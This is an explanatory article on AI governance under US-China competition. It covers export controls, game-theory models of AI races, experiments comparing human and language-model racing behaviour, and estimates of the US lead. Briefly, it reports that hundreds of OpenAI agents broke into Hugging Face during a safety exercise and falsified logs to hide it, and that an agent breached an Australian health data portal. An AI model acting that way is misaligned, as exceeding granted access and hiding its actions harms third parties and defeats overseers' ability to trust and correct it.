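# How governments can keep AI development safe and ethical while competing with other countries

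## The problem a government faces when other countries are building AI too

AI governance is the body of laws, institutions and agreements through which governments steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it resembles the regulation of medicines or aircraft. An authority sets requirements, companies show that they meet them, and the public accepts some delay in return for fewer accidents. With AI, that delay has become the main point of dispute. The United States and China both treat the technology as a source of economic and military power, and politicians, especially in Washington, worry that precautions at home will give the rival country an advantage. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law on the most capable models. The new Congress, which will have Democratic majorities from January 2027, will have to decide whether to write one.

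### Frontier models, compute and their owners

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. These models can write software, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions. A model connected to a web browser and a command line can also carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, and people then call it an agent. Such general models are hard to regulate by purpose because their useful and dangerous skills overlap. For example, engineers look for flaws in software to repair them, and attackers can use the same skill to break in. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) describes American companies struggling to safely release models that are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

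Governments single out frontier models because new abilities tend to appear in them first. Cheaper models from other developers often gain the same abilities later, so officials who watch frontier models get some warning of what will soon be widely available.

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well, and further training shapes its behaviour. Developers have found fairly consistently that more compute, together with more data, produces more capable models. Once a model is trained, a country with more chips can also run more copies of it and try more experiments.

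Compute also appeals to governments because it is physical. An algorithm can be copied in a file or carried in a researcher's head, but advanced chips come from a small number of manufacturers, and large data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Export controls, the legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign buyers or users, have therefore concentrated on chips. In November 2026, the US government tightened its restrictions again days before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

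Besides using better chips, a developer can improve its model by training it on the answers of a stronger one. This technique, known as distillation, gives the model some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of US models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the method.

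A few private companies do nearly all of this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They know far more about their models than any ministry does, but states have the legal powers to inspect, fine, license and forbid. Governments can use such powers even where there is little legislation. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked two Anthropic models on national security grounds in June 2026 and restored access several weeks later. China's government has more control. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, contrasts China's centralised approach, with national plans and censorship requirements, with an American system in which private companies lead and the government relies largely on voluntary commitments.

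### Safety and ethics

Safety and ethics are different aims, though political speeches often treat them as one. Safety means preventing severe harm from accidents, from loss of control (a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it), and from the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction or mount large cyberattacks. Lawmakers usually write about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage, and each law sets its own threshold. Ethics concerns how AI affects people even when it works exactly as its owner intended. It covers discrimination in hiring and lending, privacy, manipulation, jobs lost or made worse, and whether a human decides on the use of force.

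A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake or escapes its operator's control is safe in this sense, but a government can still use it to follow dissidents around a city. A model that treats every job applicant fairly might still help someone culture a pathogen.

A government may well pursue safety and neglect ethics. Catastrophes threaten the state, including its armed forces and officials, so even rulers with little interest in individual rights have a motive to prevent them. Ethical harms fall on particular people, often those with little political influence, and the state sometimes benefits from the harm, as it does from surveillance. Rival governments also find safety easier to discuss. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for the new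 US-China dialogue on AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His examples did not include privacy or discrimination.

The one item on the ethical list that the United States and China do discuss is human control of force. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is a little looser, since it rules out autonomy for "major military actions" without defining "major".

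The imbalance can run the other way too. China has strict rules on content and algorithms, as the Daily Jagran notes. It also has special rules for human-like AI and for agents, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language edition of the state-run Global Times. Yet China's most recent risk framework, which covers threats to labour and misuse in weapons, is optional, according to Gizmodo. This suggests that Chinese developers face firmer law on what their chatbots may say than on whether their models could help to build a weapon.

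### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as factory smoke does. A developer that releases a model three months early attracts customers, investors and staff, and its home country gains tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage. If the model then causes harm, much of it falls on people outside the company and its home country.

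Two incidents from 2026 show the pattern on a small scale, because the victims had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

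The logic is easier to see with numbers, which here are invented. An actor that looks only to its own interest goes ahead when

b > s × p × H

where b is its own gain, p the probability of an accident, H the total damage and s the share of the damage that the actor itself would bear. Suppose an early release carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $500 billion, so that the expected damage (p × H) is $5 billion.

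| Who decides | Gain | Share of damage borne | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $2 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion | Release |
| Its government | $3 billion | 40% | $2 billion | Release |
| The world as a whole | $4 billion | 100% | $5 billion | Wait |

The developer would bear only a small share of the damage because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Its government counts more of the damage but still approves, since 60% of it would fall abroad. No existing decision-maker counts the damage to everyone, and only one that did would choose to wait.

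The example does not prove that every release comes too early. If an accident were half as likely, the release would be worthwhile for the world as well. Benefits also cross borders, because foreign patients gain from faster drug discovery and foreign firms from a cheaper model, and both lose something when a release is delayed. But the arithmetic does show that whoever decides will tend to give risk too little weight. This is more true of a company than of a large country, which would suffer a good part of any disaster itself. A government must also guess what its rivals will do if it waits, a problem game theorists have modeled.

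### Pressure between companies and pressure between states

Competitive pressure is the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may gain by moving faster. It works on two levels, which have different remedies.

AI companies are under pressure to keep up with one another because customers and investors can go elsewhere. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the firm was considering slowing development and hoped its rivals would do the same, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. A company can do little to make its rivals slow down, but a government can require the same precaution of every developer in its jurisdiction, so that none falls behind the others by taking it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in an essay on 12 September, arguing that regulating all US frontier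 companies would be the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily.

No legislature can impose a common rule on states. Each government can restrain itself, bargain with its rival, or try to deny its rival what it needs. Mistrust between the United States and China is high, partly because both governments are testing what frontier models can do in offensive cyber operations. Axios observes that this makes it awkward for either to urge restraint. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side therefore sees the contest as settled.

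American opponents of AI regulation cite competition with other countries as a reason not to impose rules on companies. Bessent said in June that the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When reporters asked Trump in September about slowing down or regulating the industry, he said "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*). The implied argument is that a domestic rule would slow all American companies equally but let Chinese companies gain on them, that China would not impose an equivalent burden, and that losing the lead would be worse than the accidents the rule prevents.

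Each of these steps is open to challenge. Some rules slow developers much more than others. An incident report takes hours, while a long ban on release could put a developer a generation of models behind. Trump's statement that China has no guardrails is wrong about Chinese regulation in general but closer to the truth for catastrophic risk, where Gizmodo found only optional measures. Trump also says that the United States is far ahead, but the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that Chinese models match American ones by some measures, often at a lower price.

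Senate Democrats claimed in August that the administration's unclear, improvised approach was itself pushing American companies towards cheaper Chinese models (Gioino, 2026). Vice President JD Vance is suspicious of calls for regulation because so many AI companies are begging for it. He told reporters that this looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. His suspicion is reasonable, since large firms can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business, but it is an argument against badly drafted rules more than against regulation in general.

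### Where the main parties stand

Trump's position on AI regulation has softened but remains indefinite. In a television interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, he said that he did not mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them, but did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Until then he had mostly preferred to let companies police themselves, as in the voluntary accord that several of them signed at the White House in September. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads two presidential directives of June 2026 as a turn towards caution, whereas The Straits Times calls the June order on AI cybersecurity largely toothless. Both may be right, since policy can become more cautious without having much force. Trump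 opposes international rules, however, and in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran.

China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and presents itself as the champion of countries that lack frontier developers. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. The government has shown no interest in slowing down. Its reply to Amodei's essay, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), condemned "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" but did not address the pace of development. The offer understandably looked unattractive, because Amodei had asked for a global slowdown and, in the same essay, for continued limits on chip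 sales to China. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials do take some of the risks seriously, though, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage them to be built faster.

The European Union regulates AI by statute. Its AI Act applies to any developer, wherever based, that places a model on the EU market, and already imposes duties on makers of large models. The French commentator Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, calls this approach the opposite bet to Washington's and complains that European companies are stuck in the middle. India, a very large user of AI with limited access to the most advanced technology, prefers flexible arrangements to strict uniform rules.

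Many of the people who build frontier models want more time. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition asks for technical and governance tools that would "buy time to address emerging risks", rather than an immediate halt. The signatories know the technology well, but their companies have kept building it, and critics in both capitals have been quick to question their motives.

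### The available levers

A government that wants both safety and a competitive industry can use the following means, listed roughly in the order in which it would face them:

1. Restraint in its own country's development, where that serves the national interest whatever rivals do.
2. Measurement of its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its best current models, and a decision on how much of that time to spend on safety.
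3. Model testing, audits by independent evaluators and compulsory incident reports.
4. Binding duties for frontier developers, including published safety frameworks (written plans for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks).
5. Emergency orders to suspend the development, release or use of a dangerous model.
6. Limits on particular uses of AI, to protect rights, work and human control of force.
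7. Liability law, government purchasing and public research money.
8. Common minimum rules among countries that might otherwise undercut one another.
9. Agreements with a rival state on specific dangers.
10. Verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

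## Deciding whether holding back serves the country's own interest

A government may slow its AI industry for the sake of people abroad, but most will first ask whether their own country would gain. That depends on the rival, because a pause can be worth a great deal if the other country also pauses and very little if it does not. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller lists each player's options, assigns each player a payoff for every combination, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination from which no player would gain by changing course alone.

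### A worked example

Suppose that two equally able states must each decide whether to race towards a much more powerful AI or to pause. Winning is worth 100 points and coming second 20. If both pause, each gets 50. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if both race, and q the probability if only one does. When both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect

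(1 − p) × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 60(1 − p).

If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state can expect 100(1 − q) and the paused state 20(1 − q). The results for two levels of risk are as follows.

| | Lower risk (p = 0.3, q = 0.2) | Higher risk (p = 0.6, q = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both race | 42 each | 24 each |
| Racing alone | 80 | 45 |
| Pausing alone | 16 | 9 |

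At the lower risk, racing is always the better choice for each state. If the rival pauses, a state gets 80 by racing and 50 by pausing, and if the rival races, it gets 42 by racing and 16 by pausing. Both states therefore race and get 42 each, although each would get 50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each confess although both would be better off if they kept silent.

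A government in this position would lose by pausing alone. A promise from the rival would not help much, because the rival would gain 30 points by breaking it. To work, an agreement has to change the payoffs. If racing brought a penalty of more than 30 points, such as sanctions, each state would do better to pause whatever the other did, as long as cheating was detected.

Smaller precautions can serve a state's interest even without an agreement. Suppose one state keeps racing but tests its models more thoroughly, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 25% and its own chance of winning from 50% to 48%. Its expected payoff rises from 42 to 43.8. The tests would be worthwhile as long as its chance of winning stayed above 45%. So although the prisoner's dilemma is a good argument against a one-sided pause, it is a weak one against domestic rules that cause little delay.

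At the higher risk, a state whose rival pauses gets 50 by pausing too and only 45 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, however, it does better to race as well (24 against 9). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, and expectations decide between them. If t is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing pays when

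50t + 9(1 − t) > 45t + 24(1 − t),

which means when t is above 0.75. A government would have to be more than three-quarters sure of its rival, because misplaced trust costs it 15 points and needless racing only 5. Diplomacy has more to work with here. Both governments want the agreement to hold, so direct contact, visible first steps and ways to detect cheating can be enough to bring it about.

If a second racer added even more danger, a state could hold back without trusting its rival. With q at 0.55 and p above 0.85, it is better off pausing even if its rival races.

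The danger from a single racer therefore determines whether a country would gain by cheating on a joint pause. In this example, cheating stops being worthwhile once q passes 0.5. The extra danger from a second racer determines whether holding back alone makes sense. Politicians and experts who quote one overall probability of disaster don't answer either question.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

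The example fixes the risks in advance, whereas *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats the danger as depending on how careful the competitors are. In its model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a rival's safe victory 1 − e, and a disaster 0.

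Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore prevent an attempt to overtake only by keeping s at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level that works is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, that level rises to 0.6.

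Extra teams can raise the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread at random over a range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Knowledge of rivals can do harm for a related reason. If a team knows a competitor is just behind, it knows that a small cut in precautions may decide the race. A team that doesn't know this can expect the same cut to change its chances only slightly, so it will more often keep the precaution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect among the "information hazards" of a race. The effect depends on the assumption that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do.

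### When a moratorium would suit both states

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Their main change is that a catastrophe can do more harm than winning does good. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from losing control of the AI. The variable σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A state that pauses can still win, but more slowly.

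A joint pause is stable for a state when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where e is the base of natural logarithms and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even against a rival that races. For two equal states (L = 0.5), the formulas give these values:

| Assumptions | Cost at which a joint pause is stable | Cost at which pausing pays against a racer |
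|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they face a trust dilemma, and above the second, both pause without needing any assurance. In the first row, a joint pause can hold if states believe that losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, which is not an extreme belief. But the trust dilemma extends up to 8.9, so many governments that would like a moratorium would still race if they doubted the other side. When one state is far ahead, the model has another possible outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

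The 15% figure is somewhat questionable because it is based on opinions about something that has never happened. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% but who give higher figures for a broader class of disasters. With a risk of 5% instead of 15%, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

The paper also argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is fair evidence of public concern but weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

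### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the outlook is much bleaker. David Tan, a finance scholar, studies the moment at which a player decides whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

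- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The advantage of going first is therefore πV − I, however large D is.

Take π = 0.8, V = 50, I = 10 and D = 200. The leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −40. A rational player deploys despite the expected loss because it would lose more if its rival deployed instead. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −50 and −80, and a rational player still deploys. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D because a worse catastrophe makes more deployments unprofitable without deterring any of them.

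Fear can even speed up the race. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's sees an extra advantage in going first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in their chances of being safe. If the rival's system in this example had only a 70% chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would rise by 20 points. An American official who distrusts Chinese safety standards, or a Chinese official who distrusts American ones, could reason this way.

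This argument depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys at once if the player holds back. If both could wait, the player would be choosing between payoffs of −10 and roughly 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan uses this to explain why he disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who found that restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model has the players choose before the race starts, while his assumes it is already under way.

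A government needs to judge whether its own delay would postpone the first dangerous deployment anywhere. If its rival is well behind, it can expect a delay to do so for a time. Tan accepts this, and says that a leader with reliable evidence of its rival's position could weigh the risks in the ordinary way. He warns that near the end of the race, the same evidence might drive a country that is behind to deploy early out of desperation.

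Tan proposes making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit money, and guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains. In the example above, the loser's share would have to be about 44% for deployment decisions to match the two players' joint interest. The forfeit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, though he expects a smaller sum to help. But no authority could collect a forfeit of any size from a great power.

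Tan also predicts that smaller accidents will not slow the race. OpenAI considered slowing down after the Hugging Face break-in, which is slight evidence against his prediction.

### Slowing down when rivals can respond

Real competitors watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further above the firm gets. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β.

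The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may end up racing or pacing, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

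With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, between the cut-offs, where both outcomes are possible. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up does well if both then keep pace with safety. If the rival races regardless, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down.

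Pacing can survive because each firm knows that breaking away would start a permanent race, but this works only if the other firm can see the break. When firms keep new models private for a time before release, a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. Knowing about a rival's progress therefore helps sustain restraint here, although it was a danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. The two results are compatible because information helps most when a player still has time to use it. A government that wants pacing therefore has a reason to learn what companies have built but not released.

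Faster progress in safety also makes pacing possible in more situations, which is a reason to spend public money on it. Once capabilities are far above the safety threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model fits states only loosely. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. A state would also lose citizens, and by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a player that counts such losses should find restraint easier. On the other hand, states hide military programmes more thoroughly than companies hide products.

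### How much of the race comes from the prize

A government can bind all the companies in its territory, so it also needs to know what drives them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives. Each company wants to be first and win customers (the contest), and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates (the hazard externality).

The model covers three companies from the point at which AI automates AI engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%. Spending more on safety without slowing down reduces the risk far less. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, the probability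 would still be 53.6%.

If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average drops to 44%.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that companies put half of their compute into research, and he sets the strength of the contest to match. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives don't explain. When the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumption.

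Two of the qualitative results rest on firmer reasoning. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. Each company also races harder when there are more competitors, as long as the extra companies don't themselves add to the total danger. Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race because each company still gains as much from hurrying, although the audits may lower risk in other ways.

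A national rule on speed would leave the contest with foreign companies in place, so its effect depends on how near they are.

### People and language models in the race

All these models assume players who calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the part of a technology company against one anonymous opponent.

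In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1.0 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. They also earned a small payoff each round:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

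The researchers had registered in advance their main prediction that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%. The 90% group did not play more safely, choosing Unsafe 56.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the 60% group. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race either. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often (64.0%), but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first groups behaved.

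The rules may explain part of this. Against an opponent who always plays safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win the prize and carries only a 7% or 10% risk of a setback. Participants could therefore choose Unsafe once without much fear of either maximum risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

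The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind predicted more Unsafe choices after rounds in which both had played safe, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the first-round choice. Even the effect of imitation fell slightly short of significance in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand (p = 0.057). The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory and do not claim to have shown causation.

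Both researchers took part in a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Most models kept to a narrow style of play, whereas people varied widely.

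Races with three to five players showed no general rule for how models respond to falling behind. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last, but the pattern reversed when the instructions gave it a risk-loving character. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one model, a small Qwen model outside the main seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A ministry that used language models to simulate a foreign government could easily get an answer that depends on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

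Human subjects are a better guide to how ministers would behave, but still a rough one. The participants played for a few pounds and could not talk to their opponents. They risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not test how people treat a danger to everyone. Ministers have advisers, intelligence reports and time to think, and they can call the other side. They also answer to voters and generals who may punish them for falling behind. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

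### Using the models in a real decision

A state's governing party, ministries and companies each have their own interests, so the state does not have one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States also competes in domestic politics, with a presidential election every four years, and may favour short-term gains that the country as a whole would reject. Trump's talk of winning may reflect a president's payoffs more than those of 340 million Americans. Outsiders know even less about how Chinese leaders weigh victory against disaster.

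The competition also involves more than two countries. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-state model by arguing that compute and talent are highly concentrated. That is reasonable for now, but they expect additional states to make a moratorium harder to sustain. A pause by the United States and China would be worth less to both if a third country could use it to catch up.

The greatest difficulty is that the probabilities are disputed. In the worked example, a joint pause is stable if a lone racer has a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe and unstable if the chance is 45%. No expert can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish these two figures. A government that waits until it is certain which case it faces will wait indefinitely. It does better to start with precautions that are worthwhile in both cases, such as tests that take little time.

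Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the United States thinks the example's higher-risk column is correct and China thinks the lower-risk one is. China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will race too, even though it would have kept to a joint pause. The United States would then gain by convincing China of the danger, so sharing evidence of accidents and dangerous capabilities would serve its own interest.

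## Measuring the lead and deciding how much of it to spend on safety

A short delay for safety is easier to defend than a long one, but what counts as short depends on the size of the country's lead. The claim that a safety rule would lose the race to China depends on how long the American lead is and how much delay the rule would cause. Analysts can estimate both, though they can estimate the lead only roughly.

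### Estimates of the lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Governments also run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones across several fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on dangerous abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. Stanford University's annual AI Index is broader and finds the United States and China close to level, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

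Several of these comparisons concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
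| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese models and the closed frontier, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Stanford, 2026 | Top Chinese and top American models | 2.7% in performance |

Stanford's figure may describe much the same situation as the others, although it suggests a tie and they suggest a clear American lead. A percentage gap is of little use to a government until someone converts it into time. When China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Epoch AI gave it 157.3 points. The best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. The difference is about 3%, but the top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points represent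 more than four months of progress.

The conversion is awkward because companies release models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the frontier model that scores just above it, compare it with the one just below, or compare smooth trend lines. American developers passed Kimi K3's level between 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2 points), and 5 March, when it released GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). Kimi K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind when matched with the lower-scoring model and 4.4 months behind when matched with the higher-scoring one.

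Epoch's average lag of four months for open-weight models also depends on how it defines catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The standard is generous, since an open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test data. When Epoch requires a strictly higher score, the average grows to six months.

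### Why none of these is simply the US-China lead

Open-weight models and Chinese models are different categories. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI and Nvidia have released open-weight models. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models have come from China. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, Epoch's open-weight gap would widen without any change in China's AI capabilities.

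AISI's result is narrower still because it covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

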